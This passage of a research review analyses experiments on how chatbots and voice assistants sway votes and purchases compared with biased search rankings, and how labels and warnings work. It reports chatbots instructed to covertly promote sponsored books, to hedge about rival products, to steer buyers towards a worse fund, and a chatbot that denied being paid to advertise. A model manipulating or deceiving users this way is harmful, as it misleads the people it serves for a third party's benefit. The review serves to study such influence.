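| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
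| Poland, 2025 (first round) | 2,118 | 9.9 | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |

These gaps add together the effects of two chatbots pushing in opposite directions, so they overstate the effect of one. Changes from before to after the chat are closer to the measure in Epstein's experiments. Harris gained 2.1 points among people who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot, and Trump gained 1.4 among those who talked to the pro-Trump one. The paper's figures imply that Harris started with about 49% of the vote and Trump with about 40%, which gives a VMP of roughly 4%. In Canada, Carney gained 5.0 points and Poilievre 7.2, for a VMP of about 16%.

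The Canadian figure is close to the 10% to 15% range for a single biased search about well-known candidates, and the American figure is well below that range.

The American figure is low partly because voters knew the candidates, but also because almost nine in ten participants had already chosen Harris or Trump before the chat. Epstein's team excluded decided voters from its Clinton–Trump search experiment. Undecided Americans would probably have moved more.

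Lin and colleagues also tested a Massachusetts ballot question on legalising psychedelic drugs, with about 500 people. Among the 193 who had no strong view, those whose chatbot argued for "yes" ended up 22.7 points higher on a 100-point scale of support than those whose chatbot argued for "no". That is about eight times the gap for Harris and Trump. The sample was small and left out people with firm opinions, but the result suggests that similar conversations can have a large or a small effect depending on how settled people's views are.

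Much of the persuasive effect came from the chatbot's use of facts and evidence. When the researchers told it to avoid them, the gap on the preference scale fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. Removing personalisation made no significant difference in Poland.

According to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Epstein's spoken-answer experiments have no such follow-up.

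### What makes a political chatbot persuasive?

In a companion study in Science, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes on a much larger scale. Some researchers, including David Rand of MIT, worked on both papers, so the two are not fully independent. In the companion study, 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

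The most persuasive of the standard models, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, raised agreement by 11.8 points, and Grok-3 raised it by 9.1. These gains can't be converted into votes, because someone whose agreement rises from 20 to 32 still opposes the policy.

Models were most persuasive when told to use facts and evidence, producing a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points when told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

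The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. When GPT-4o was told to give lots of information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. But falsehood doesn't seem to be what persuades people, since telling one model to invent facts made it less accurate without making it more persuasive.

About 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. This is similar to the Nature result and makes it unlikely that participants were only trying to please the researchers.

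### What happens when nobody tells the chatbot to persuade?

Most people who ask an assistant a political question want information rather than a debate, and an experiment on history summaries is closer to that situation. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, had 1,912 Americans read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia's summaries, while others read accurate summaries by GPT-4o. Everyone then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

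Readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47 and readers of GPT-4o's ordinary summaries averaged 3.57. A deliberately liberal version raised the average to 3.67, and a deliberately conservative one lowered it to 3.36. Shu and colleagues describe the ordinary summaries as moving readers from a moderate stance to a somewhat liberal one. That makes the effect sound bigger than it was, since the average would rise by 0.1 if one reader in ten moved a single step along the scale.

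Karell calls the effects modest but suggests in AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* that they could compound if someone often asks chatbots for facts. This is possible, but the experiment tested only two summaries in one sitting.

A chatbot's political slant can also affect people who belong to the other party. The University of Washington's *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people's political views* describes a study in which Jillian Fisher, Katharina Reinecke and other researchers had Democrats and Republicans make political decisions with help from ChatGPT. Members of both parties who used a liberal or conservative version leaned further towards its side than those who used the base model.

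### Is a chatbot more influential than a search engine?

Chatbots and search engines seem to have similar effects on people's political beliefs when neither is deliberately biased. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,147 people in Britain to research political topics, including immigration and climate change, with a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by almost the same amount. Their political opinions also changed by similar amounts. The chatbot users took about 18 minutes and the search engine users about 20.

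*AI chatbots and political learning*, by Taylor and Richey, reports two American experiments, on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned about as much as people who used Google and were about as confident in what they had learned.

In their second experiment, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o to argue for a randomly chosen side, and this changed people's beliefs no more than the ordinary version did. The result is harder to interpret because the main test measured belief in true and false statements, not movement towards the side the chatbot was arguing for. If some chatbots pulled people one way and some the other, the shifts could have cancelled out. The result may therefore be compatible with the large shifts that Hackenburg and colleagues got from the same family of models, despite the apparent conflict.

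None of these studies gave one group a slanted list and another a slanted chatbot answer on the same question. *AI-Supported Information Seeking*, the 2026 experiment on ranked-choice voting, draws on SEME but doesn't describe a group that used a ranked list. The evidence suggests that ordinary chatbots and search engines inform people about equally well, but it doesn't show which a manipulator could use more effectively.

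### Why are the shifts smaller for familiar candidates?

A simple model, with invented numbers, shows how much prior knowledge could matter. Suppose people's view of a candidate is the average of everything they have heard. For someone who has heard three facts about Scott Morrison, a fourth makes up a quarter of their view, while for someone who has heard 199 things about Donald Trump, one more makes up only one two-hundredth. Real voters don't weigh every fact equally, and party loyalty matters too, but the model explains why the effect of a single claim can depend so much on what voters have already heard.

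Other experiments mostly fit this explanation. Xu and colleagues found that AI summaries stressing benefits had more effect on the attitudes of people who were less familiar with the issue, but they found no such pattern for summaries stressing harms. In Wang and colleagues' podcast experiment, attitudes changed more on moderately controversial topics, such as whether obesity is a disease, than on highly controversial ones, such as abortion.

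The evidence on trust is less consistent. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* found that people who already trusted AI were harder to sway, but Lin and colleagues found larger effects in Canada among people who trusted AI more. Xu and colleagues also found that some effects of the summaries were stronger among people with more trust in AI. Because these results conflict, trust can't explain why Dyslexa's effects were so large.

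Loosely held opinions can also move a long way outside Epstein's laboratory. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had some Americans talk to a chatbot that openly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. One conversation shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points, close to the 23-point shift after one of Dyslexa's answers. The simulator's results are therefore plausible for subjects on which people have no firm opinion, but they are a poor guide to an election between famous candidates.

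### From a conversation to one spoken answer

A conversation gives the AI several advantages over a single reply. It lasts minutes instead of seconds, leaves room for dozens of claims, and lets the AI respond to objections. People can also challenge the AI, but on average this doesn't seem to protect them from being persuaded. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI conversations to reading a 200-word persuasive message. The conversations were 41% more persuasive with one model and 52% more persuasive with another.

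In the same comparison, a message with no back-and-forth had about two-thirds of a conversation's effect. If that ratio also held for candidates, a 200-word written message would have won Harris or Trump between 1 and 1.5 extra votes in every 100, and a Canadian candidate about 3 to 5. This is a rough guess, because the ratio comes from British opinions about policies. Dyslexa's reply about the United States was also only about 30 words long. Speech might give it a small advantage over text, though, as it did for product recommendations.

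The main part of Velez and colleagues' experiment tested something closer to a passing remark. They built a chatbot that 3,160 people used for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's version quietly argued against each user's view of basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The sentences naming the policy usually totalled about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open debate.

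The remarks moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of the open debate (0.36). The estimated shift on the $1,500 payment was one percentage point, which was not statistically significant.

The overall effect was small partly because four in ten users never received such a remark, but the estimated effect on those who did was still only 0.068. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect grew over time, which counts against the idea that small nudges compound.

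The effect may instead have faded between remarks. It was 0.10 standard deviations among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject in the day before the final survey, and 0.06 among those with an opening in the previous week. These groups depended on what users chose to talk about, so the comparison is only suggestive.

These users hadn't asked about basic income. Someone who asks an assistant which candidate is better wants an answer and will probably pay more attention to it, so the field experiment may underestimate the effect of a direct reply. But such requests are rare. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of conversations with its chatbot Claude in late September 2026, about five weeks before the US midterm elections. About 0.01% of American conversations included a request for a voting recommendation. Broader political questions are more common. Luettgau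 and colleagues estimate that up to 13% of eligible British voters used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote in the week before the 2024 election.

No one appears to have measured how votes change after an assistant speaks one sentence about a well-known candidate. The closest evidence on a bare recommendation, such as "Carney is the better choice", comes from Lin and colleagues, who told some chatbots to avoid facts. That instruction reduced the chatbots' effect on people's preferences by more than half in Canada and more than three-quarters in Poland, even though they still had a whole conversation to persuade people.

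## Does a chatbot's recommendation steer purchases more than a high rank does?

A chatbot can steer purchases far more than a high rank does, but only if its owner tells it to sell. A chatbot that puts a product first and describes it neutrally steers purchases little more than a search page does. The best evidence comes from Salvi and colleagues, who gave people the same shopping task with either a search engine or a chatbot in January and February 2026.

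### How did the book experiment work?

The participants were 2,012 Americans who read e-books at least once or twice a week. Each chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 popular titles, priced between $2.99 and $10, to receive after the study. The researchers randomly picked which fifth of the books each person saw would be sponsored, so someone unaffected by the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

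On a real site, publishers pay to promote the books they expect to sell, so a promoted book may sell well because it is good. Here the same novel could be sponsored for one reader and not for the next, which removes that problem.

One group used an ordinary search engine that returned 50 books per search, ten to a page, with two sponsored books at the top of every page. Everyone else typed requests to a chatbot, which searched the same catalogue and showed a row of five books at a time, with the sponsored one first. Each chatbot ran on one of five leading models of the time: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and two Chinese models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b.

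Some chatbots used only placement, others were told to persuade people to choose the sponsored books, and a third version was told to do so without people noticing. The table leaves out another 400 people, who saw a "Sponsored" label during active persuasion and chose sponsored books nearly as often as people who saw no label.

| Group | People | Chose a sponsored book | Points above chance | Kept the book instead of taking $1 | Kept it after learning about the sponsorship |
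|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, placement | 402 | 22.4% | 2.4 | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chat, placement | 403 | 26.8% | 6.8 | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Chat, active persuasion | 404 | 61.2% | 41.2 | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Chat, concealed persuasion | 403 | 40.7% | 20.7 | 38.2% | 33.0% |

Moving from a list to a chat raised the rate at which people chose promoted products by only 4.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Telling the chatbot to persuade people raised it by another 34.4 points. Even when the chatbot concealed its persuasion and most people failed to notice it, the rate rose to about twice the chance level.

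The rate for chat placement was clearly above chance and the rate for search placement was not, but the two rates don't differ significantly. The true difference could be anywhere from about 4 points in favour of search to 13 in favour of chat, so these results don't show that placement works in a chat and fails on a search page.

The five models had similar effects, but only about 80 people used each model in each group, so the experiment could have missed moderate differences between them.

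The gap between 22.4% and 61.2% also reflects changes in both the interface and the wording. The search page had only ranking bias, while the persuasive chatbots added content bias. No group saw a search page with glowing descriptions of the sponsored books and dull descriptions of the others. Such a page might have closed much of the gap, so the experiment can't show how much the persuasion depended on conversation.

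### Did people want the books they chose?

After choosing, participants could keep their book or take one dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots produced "genuine conviction", because people who had merely given in to the chatbot would have taken the money more often. (The researchers later found that they couldn't deliver the e-books and paid people the retail price instead, but nobody knew this during the study.)

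That conclusion is too strong. The average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, yet about two-thirds of the search group preferred a dollar to the book they had chosen. If most people barely wanted the books they chose for themselves, similar interest in the promoted books is weak evidence for the conclusion. The figures also cover everyone in each group, including the 39% of the active persuasion group who chose a book that wasn't sponsored.

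The extra sponsored choices would still matter to a publisher. If people kept sponsored and unsponsored books equally often, about 23 in every 100 people in the active persuasion group kept a sponsored book (61.2% × 37.6%), compared with 7 in 100 in the search group.

The researchers then told participants which books were sponsored and let them decide again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups, by 3.2 points with chat placement, and by a non-significant 1.2 points with search. Under active persuasion, 26 of about 152 people who had kept their book gave it up, and five switched from the dollar to the book. Giving up the book made sense for anyone who had chosen it because the chatbot praised it.

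People rated the shopping experience about 4.2 out of 5 with the chat placement and active persuasion chatbots, compared with 3.8 with the search engine. But they were no more confident that the book would suit them.

### Why did the top of the search page do so little?

In the search group, 90 people chose a sponsored book, compared with about 80 expected by chance. This is hard to reconcile with a strong SEME among consumers. If shoppers trusted the top of the page as much as Epstein and Robertson's American voters seemed to, they should have chosen the two books at the top of every page much more often.

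A weak version could still be right. A rise from 20% to 22.4% is a relative increase of 12%, within the VMP of 10% to 15% that Epstein's teams found after a single biased search about well-known candidates. The VMP of 37% for the Australian candidates would correspond to a rise from 20% to about 27%, just above the upper end of the experiment's confidence interval (26.5%). The result therefore fits a small effect of rank, or none, better than a large one.

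Readers' tastes may explain why the effect was small, since someone looking for a crime novel won't choose a romance just because it comes first. Two-thirds of the participants read at least two books a month, so most probably knew what they liked, much as Indian voters knew Modi and Gandhi.

Random sponsorship also made the top places less useful. The software picked two of the ten books on each page at random and moved them to the top, so the closest match to a search often came third. A real advertiser would try to appear in searches that suited its book, and Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that better matching could make promotion more effective.

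The number of pages may also have mattered, because people willing to look through several pages were probably also willing to look past the first two books on each one. Ursu found that a high rank brought hotels more clicks but no more bookings per click, so rank should matter less when people look at most of the options. Looking at more pages didn't make sponsored books rarer, since every page had the same share of them.

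The experiment also differs from SEME experiments in what appeared at the top. When every link on the first screen praises Gillard, each page a voter reads strengthens the case for her. One sponsored novel doesn't strengthen the case for another, and the two compete for the same choice.

### How did the chatbots persuade people?

Salvi and colleagues identified 11 techniques in the conversations, six for promoting a book and five for putting people off its rivals. They had three AI models check all 1,207 conversations with persuasive chatbots for these techniques, and counted a technique only when all three models found it. The results closely matched those of two human readers on a test sample.

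When actively persuading, the chatbots almost always used superlatives and emotional language for sponsored books and rarely did for the others, a gap of 96 percentage points. They linked sponsored books to the reader's tastes 65 points more often. They gave caveats or warnings about other books 55 points more often than about sponsored ones, and gave the others flat, minimal descriptions 42 points more often. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. The chatbots rarely gave outright false praise.

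Hedging more about rival books than about sponsored ones was the best predictor that a reader would choose a sponsored book. With the other techniques held constant, a conversation in which the chatbot hedged about every rival and never about a sponsored book would be 20.9 percentage points more likely to end in a sponsored choice than one in which it hedged about both equally. The figure was 18.9 points for describing rivals flatly and 11.8 for linking the sponsored book to the reader's tastes.

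Praise had no significant association with success, but it may still have helped. Nearly every conversation contained praise, so there were almost none without it for comparison. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but still conclude that the chatbots influenced people more by criticising the alternatives than by praising the sponsored books.

The associations also don't prove that hedging caused people to choose sponsored books. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbots' instructions, but each chatbot chose its techniques during the conversation, so a reader's attitude could have affected both the hedging and the choice of book. A reader who says "I'm open to anything" might give the chatbot more chances to dismiss other books and might also be easier to persuade. Or a reader might show interest in the sponsored book early on, and the chatbot might respond by saying more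 about it and less about the rest.

The concealed version offers some indirect evidence that the chatbots' techniques affected people's choices. Chatbots told to be subtle linked books to readers' tastes about half as much and almost stopped describing rival books more flatly, and people chose sponsored books much less often. In the researchers' statistical model, differences in the 11 techniques accounted for 57% of the drop. But the instruction to be subtle changed many things at once, so a better test would tell one chatbot only to praise the sponsored books and another only to hedge about the rest.

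It's unclear how these techniques would work in a single recommendation. "Try the Bellevue" doesn't mention the Station Hotel, and that omission could work like an extreme version of a flat description. But it gives a traveller who already has the Station Hotel in mind no reason to reject it.

### Have other experiments found similar effects?

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), an earlier experiment, also found that a chatbot could steer people between two books, Haruki Murakami's *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*. In the experiment, 528 people in Britain had ten minutes to ask a GPT-4 chatbot about the novels. The chatbot had instructions to favour one subtly, without lying. It mentioned the favoured book about 15 times per conversation and the other about 9 times.

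In one conversation, a reader said they liked fantasy and crime. The chatbot, which was promoting *Norwegian Wood*, said that *Kafka on the Shore* was closer to fantasy but suggested that the more realistic *Norwegian Wood* would be a refreshing change.

Reversing the direction of the chatbot's steering changed the choices of about 36% of participants. This is close to the 37-point gap between the pro-Gillard and pro-Abbott groups in the US online experiment on search rankings, which also offered two options. But people choosing between two novels by the same author may have had little reason to prefer either, and the purchase was hypothetical. The chatbot experiment had no search group, so it can't show whether the chatbot was more effective than a high rank.

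The experiment also had no neutral chatbot. Werner and colleagues argue that a neutral chatbot would have produced a result in the middle. That result would probably have fallen between those of the two groups, but not necessarily halfway, so the experiment doesn't show how far the chatbot moved people towards each book.

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) did include a group without advice, and one of its two products was objectively better. Participants decided how much to invest in each of six periods, then chose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary index. The first fund charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, and the second charged 6 units and 3%. For someone investing 100 units at a time, the first fund left 89.2 units of each purchase after fees (98 × 0.91) and the second left 91.2 (94 × 0.97), before any change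 in the index. For someone investing 50 at a time, the first fund was better.

Without advice, 64% of investors chose the better fund. When a chatbot promoted that fund, 87% chose it, but when the chatbot promoted the worse one, 34% did. Telling investors that a bank might profit from their choice made no significant difference. Human advisers who earned a commission had smaller effects, with 80% of investors choosing the better fund when the adviser promoted it and 49% when the adviser promoted the worse one.

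The chatbot led many people to pick the worse product, so its influence went beyond choices between equally good ones. However, the experiment's payment formula implies that picking the wrong fund reduced an investor's expected payment by less than nine pence. People might check a chatbot's advice more carefully when their pension is at stake.

Chatbots that aren't instructed to sell may also change what people buy. In Zac and Gal's *The price of advice* (2025), every chatbot group spent more than a group that used ordinary online search. ProMarket reports that the 265 participants each had 15 euros to buy clothing on Amazon and could keep the change. Some used ordinary ChatGPT or Gemini, while others used a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive products, which raised spending by more than one euro on average. The products that chatbot users bought had no better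 ratings than those bought through ordinary search.

Zac and Gal attribute the extra spending to the chatbots' wording and to people seeing more premium brands. In the book experiment, Salvi and colleagues found a small difference between search and chat placement, but they measured only whether people chose randomly promoted books, so their main result wouldn't reveal a general shift towards expensive or famous ones. An ordinary chatbot could therefore change which brands sell without promoting a particular product any better than a search page does.

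Position may matter more in a chat than it does with filters. Allu and Kagan had 362 people choose live events, and 62.8% of those who used only the chat picked one of the first ten events they saw, compared with 49.0% of those who used filters. The chat group was also less satisfied with the chosen event, rating it 5.3 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.9 for the filter group.

However, the filtered list was in date order, while the chatbot put the events that best matched the person's request first. People had more reason to choose from the top of the chatbot's list, so the difference doesn't show that they trusted the chatbot's ranking more. The experiment also didn't include any sponsored events.

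In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people decided how much of a real £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT or another person, but neither kind of conversation changed their decision. This suggests that talking to a chatbot doesn't always change behaviour. However, donating differs from buying, and people may have firmer views about giving money away than about which novel to read.

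### What if the assistant speaks and offers only one product?

Salvi and colleagues' chatbots replied in text and showed five books at a time, so readers could always compare the sponsored book with four others. The experiment also covered only one shopping session and one kind of product. It shows that an AI can sell effectively, but it didn't test a single spoken recommendation.

Studies that used speech have different gaps. In *Recommendation Modality Affects Choice*, an early poster, Mariadassou, Bechler and Levav (2019) had 724 people choose among three products, one of which was recommended. As in the team's later experiments, people were more likely to choose the recommended product when they heard the recommendation than when they read it, but they still had two other products to choose from.

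In the battery experiment, Alexa offered one product at a time, and about half of the shoppers accepted the first. The experiment had no comparison group that chose from a ranked list.

The formula from the hotel example, a + (1 − a)s, allows a rough comparison with a single recommendation. Suppose an assistant names one sponsored book, a share *a* of readers accept it immediately, and the rest later choose it at the chance rate of 20%. The assistant would match search placement if 3% accepted immediately, chat placement if about 9% did, and active persuasion if about 52% did.

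If nobody who turned the book down came back to it, the assistant would need acceptance rates of 22% and 27% to match the two kinds of placement, and 61% to match active persuasion. The 50% acceptance rate for batteries is well above the rate needed to match either kind of placement, but slightly below the rate needed to match active persuasion.

People probably care more about which novel they read than which batteries they buy, so fewer might accept the first offer. But even half that acceptance rate would exceed the rate for the top of the search page. A single spoken recommendation could therefore plausibly lead to more purchases than a high rank, but fewer than a chatbot that argues for a product. Researchers could test this by adding two groups to the book experiment, one that reads a single neutral recommendation and one that hears it.

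## Do people notice the steering, and do labels or warnings weaken it?

Most people don't notice when a single answer steers them, and a short label such as "Sponsored" or "AI-generated" does little to protect them. Warnings that reveal which side a system favours work better, and have cut its influence by about half. But researchers have tested those warnings only on screens, where people can reread them and often have other results to look at.

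### How often do people notice?

Epstein's teams asked participants whether anything had "bothered" them, rather than asking directly about bias, which could have put the idea into their heads. They then searched the written replies for words such as "biased" or "slanted". By this measure, 8.1% of people noticed a biased list in Epstein and colleagues' 2017 experiment, and 19.7% did in the 2022 experiment.

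Only 4.9% of participants noticed the bias after one spoken answer from Dyslexa, the simulated Alexa. The rate was 23.5% after four answers and 40.7% after six. A single answer that makes Scott Morrison look good sounds ordinary because listeners have nothing to compare it with, but six in a row form a pattern. When the researchers masked the second answer, 7.1% noticed the bias after six.

These rates probably understate how many people noticed the bias. In 2017, some participants saw a banner saying that the ranking was biased and naming the candidate it favoured, but only 21.5% of them mentioned bias afterwards. The others can't all have missed the banner, so many must have known about the bias without mentioning it. Similarly, only 4.9% of participants mentioned bias in Dyslexa, but some of the other 95% may have noticed it.

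Salvi and colleagues asked their book shoppers more directly whether they had noticed bias or promotional steering, and which books the system had favoured if they had. When the chatbot actively tried to persuade people, 22.3% reported bias, compared with 14.6% when it also concealed its persuasion. Those who noticed active persuasion were usually right about the books, since 80.1% of the ones they named were sponsored.

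The detection accuracy score combines the two questions. It is the share of the books a person named that were sponsored, or zero for anyone who reported no bias. The average was 17.9% for active persuasion, 9.5% for concealed persuasion, 3.6% for chat placement and 2.9% for search placement, so seeing a list did not help shoppers notice that it had been manipulated. The few who suspected the search page were mostly guessing, since 24.4% of the books they named were sponsored and chance would give about 20%.

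### Do people who notice resist?

Epstein and colleagues report that people who noticed the bias in a ranked list moved more towards the favoured candidate than those who didn't. If seeing the ranking had helped people discount it, those who noticed the bias should have moved less. The pattern was mixed for answer boxes and speech. The shifts below, in points, come from vote counts worked out from the published VMPs.

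| What people saw or heard | Number who noticed | VMP: noticed / did not | Shift in points: noticed / did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased list (2017) | 65 of 800 | 67.9% / 36.8% | 29 / 18 |
| Biased list (2022) | 41 of 208 | 68.8% / 39.5% | 27 / 20 |
| Biased list and biased box | 58 of 213 | 76.9% / 40.7% | 34 / 24 |
| Balanced list and biased box | 23 of 119 | 12.5% / 44.4% | 4 / 17 |
| One spoken answer | 7 of 142 | 33.3% / 44.3% | 14 / 23 |
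| Four spoken answers | 36 of 153 | 21.7% / 75.0% | 14 / 36 |
| Six spoken answers | 59 of 145 | 63.3% / 67.4% | 32 / 36 |

Epstein and colleagues attribute the difference to conditioning. They think people who have learned to trust higher-ranked search results accept a biased ranking even when they notice the bias, but trust an assistant less once they notice its bias.

The evidence for lists is weaker than the VMPs suggest. In the 2022 list experiment, support for the favoured candidate rose from 16 to 27 among the 41 people who noticed, and from 86 to 120 among the 167 who didn't. Those who noticed started with less support (39% against 51%), which makes their VMP larger. There is almost no difference in the fairer comparison, which includes only people who didn't support the favoured candidate at the start. The net gain was 11 out of 25 (44%) among those who noticed and 34 out of 81 (42%)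 among the rest.

The same method gives a larger gap in the 2017 data, 51% versus 36%, but only 37 of the people who noticed the steering had started on the other side.

The significance tests in the 2022 paper don't help, because they treat a VMP as the share of a group that changed sides. The z-scores match that calculation even for a group of eight people with a VMP of 300%, and a share can't exceed 100%. The safest reading is that noticing a biased list doesn't make people resist it, but it may not make them easier to persuade either.

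For spoken answers, the strongest sign of resistance comes from the group that heard four. Among the 36 people who noticed the steering, the number supporting the candidate rose from 23 (64%) to 28 (78%). Among the 117 who didn't notice, it rose from 56 (48%) to 98 (84%). Again, the two groups started at different levels, but this time those who noticed began with more support and had less room to move. Relative to the number of people who hadn't supported the candidate at first, the net gain was 5 out of 13 for those who noticed and 42 out of 61 for the rest. This looks like resistance, though 13 people is a very small sample.

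Noticing a spoken bias does not seem to make people resist it, since there was little sign of resistance after six answers, when far more people noticed. The answer-box result is also fragile, because support among those who noticed went from eight people to nine. For one spoken answer, the case closest to a single recommendation, it went from three to four.

People who notice bias also differ from those who don't. Those who noticed biased lists had started with less support for the favoured candidate, perhaps because praise for a candidate is more likely to bother someone who dislikes that candidate. They may also read more carefully, since in 2017 they clicked on more of the lower-ranked results than other people did. To measure the effect of noticing, researchers have to cause it, for example by warning a random half of the participants.

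### Which warnings worked on ranked lists?

In the 2017 study, 3,600 people from 39 countries searched for information about David Cameron and Ed Miliband shortly before the 2015 British election. A third saw no warning. Another third saw a banner with a caution symbol and the name of the candidate the ranking favoured. The rest saw the banner plus a mark beside every result showing which candidate that result favoured.

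The VMP was 39.0% with no warning, 22.1% with the banner and 13.8% with the banner and marks. Together, the banner and marks removed almost two-thirds of the effect. On the 11-point voting scale, the gap between the two biased groups shrank from 2.71 points to 1.70 and then to 0.75.

Most people who saw a warning didn't mention bias afterwards, but the warning seems to have worked on them too. With the detailed warning, the VMP was 13.3% among those who didn't mention bias and 15.9% among those who did, so people's written comments were a poor guide to whether the warning had affected them.

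The detailed warning seems to have worked partly by sending people to other results. The first 15 results favoured one candidate and the last 15 favoured the other. People who could see the marks spent more time on the 16th result, the first to favour the other candidate, and clicked on it more often. A traveller who hears a single hotel recommendation has no other results to look at, and would have to ask the same assistant about other hotels.

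Only alternating the results between the candidates removed the effect completely, since a list ordered that way favours neither candidate. A single spoken answer can't alternate, but an assistant could recommend each candidate to half of its users. That would keep the overall vote balanced while still swaying each listener.

### Why did a "Sponsored" label do so little for book buyers?

In the book experiment, Salvi and colleagues warned 400 people that the chatbot would promote some products, and put a "Sponsored" label beside each promoted book. The chatbot still tried to persuade them. Of these people, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of those who saw no warning or label.

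The drop of 5.7 points was not statistically significant. Judging by the standard errors, the true effect could be between a drop of about 12 points and a rise of about 1. Even with a 12-point drop, people would have chosen sponsored books more than twice as often as expected by chance. The comparison is also imperfect because the researchers ran the unlabelled group in January and the labelled one in February.

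Detection accuracy was 35.1% with the label, the highest of any group but surprisingly low for people who had read a warning. The wording of the question may partly explain this. Someone who saw an open label may not have thought of the promotion as "bias", and would then have scored zero. Salvi and colleagues similarly suggest that people saw which books were sponsored but didn't connect the sponsorship with the chatbot's arguments.

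The debriefing results support their explanation. When the researchers told people about the sponsorship and the purpose of the study, the share keeping their book fell by 5.0 points in the labelled group, about the same as in the unlabelled persuasion groups. If the label had already told people everything that mattered to them, the debriefing should have changed fewer minds in the labelled group than in the others.

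The timing of a label may also affect how well it works. In Jansen and Resnick's search experiment, labels put people off sponsored links in the list, but not off the pages once they had opened them. A search label appears while people are still deciding what to read, whereas in a chat it arrives with the sales pitch, so people have less chance to avoid the pitch. The chatbots also sometimes presented a book's sponsorship as a sign of quality.

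All the labelled chatbots were trying to persuade people. Salvi and colleagues didn't label the books in the placement groups, so their experiment can't show whether a label would weaken the effect of a neutral recommendation such as "The Bellevue, three stars, near the station".

### Does it help to reveal what the chatbot is trying to do?

A warning can weaken a chatbot's influence when it reveals the chatbot's purpose. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults chatted with an AI that argued for one of 60 policies. Everyone had read that the conversation came from a campaign promoting the policy. A third saw no further disclosure, a third saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method and an order to hide its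 goal.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no disclosure and by 13.1 with the AI label, but by only 6.3 when people had seen the instructions. People who saw the instructions also argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative.

The AI label didn't weaken the steering, even though 97.8% of the people who saw it remembered it. At least 98% of every group, including the one with no label, knew they were talking to an AI, so people learned nothing new from the label, whereas they did from the chatbot's instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't tell which part of the disclosure mattered most, and reading that a chatbot has been told to hide its goal is probably more alarming than reading that a hotel paid a fee.

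A more general warning was less successful in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that took their side. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted it slightly less, but they were about as sure they had been in the right and no more willing to make amends. The study could have missed a small effect.

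The difference may be that Ibrahim and colleagues' banner described something the chatbot might do, while Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure showed what it had been instructed to do. The topics were also very different, and people may find it easier to doubt an argument about public policy than to doubt a chatbot that agrees with them about a quarrel.

The 2017 warnings on ranked lists fit this explanation, because they named the favoured candidate and worked better when they marked each result. The label in the book experiment was also specific, but it only showed which books were sponsored, not that the chatbot was adding caveats to the others. A shopper who knew that might have asked the chatbot to describe a rival book more fairly.

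### Can people spot an advertisement inside an answer?

In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked product advertisements into its replies. The 179 participants used it for three set tasks and one of their own, and had a few minutes to use it freely. Some saw no advertisements, some saw unlabelled ones, and some saw ones with a "Sponsored" link modelled on Google's.

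Between 67% and 88% of the people in the advertising groups noticed products or brands, but fewer realised these were advertisements. One participant noticed Coursera and LinkedIn and assumed the chatbot had named them because they were popular and trustworthy. About half of the people shown the "Sponsored" link didn't notice it, and only three or four people clicked on it. About 18 people asked the chatbot about the advertising. Asking isn't a reliable check, since one person complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise.

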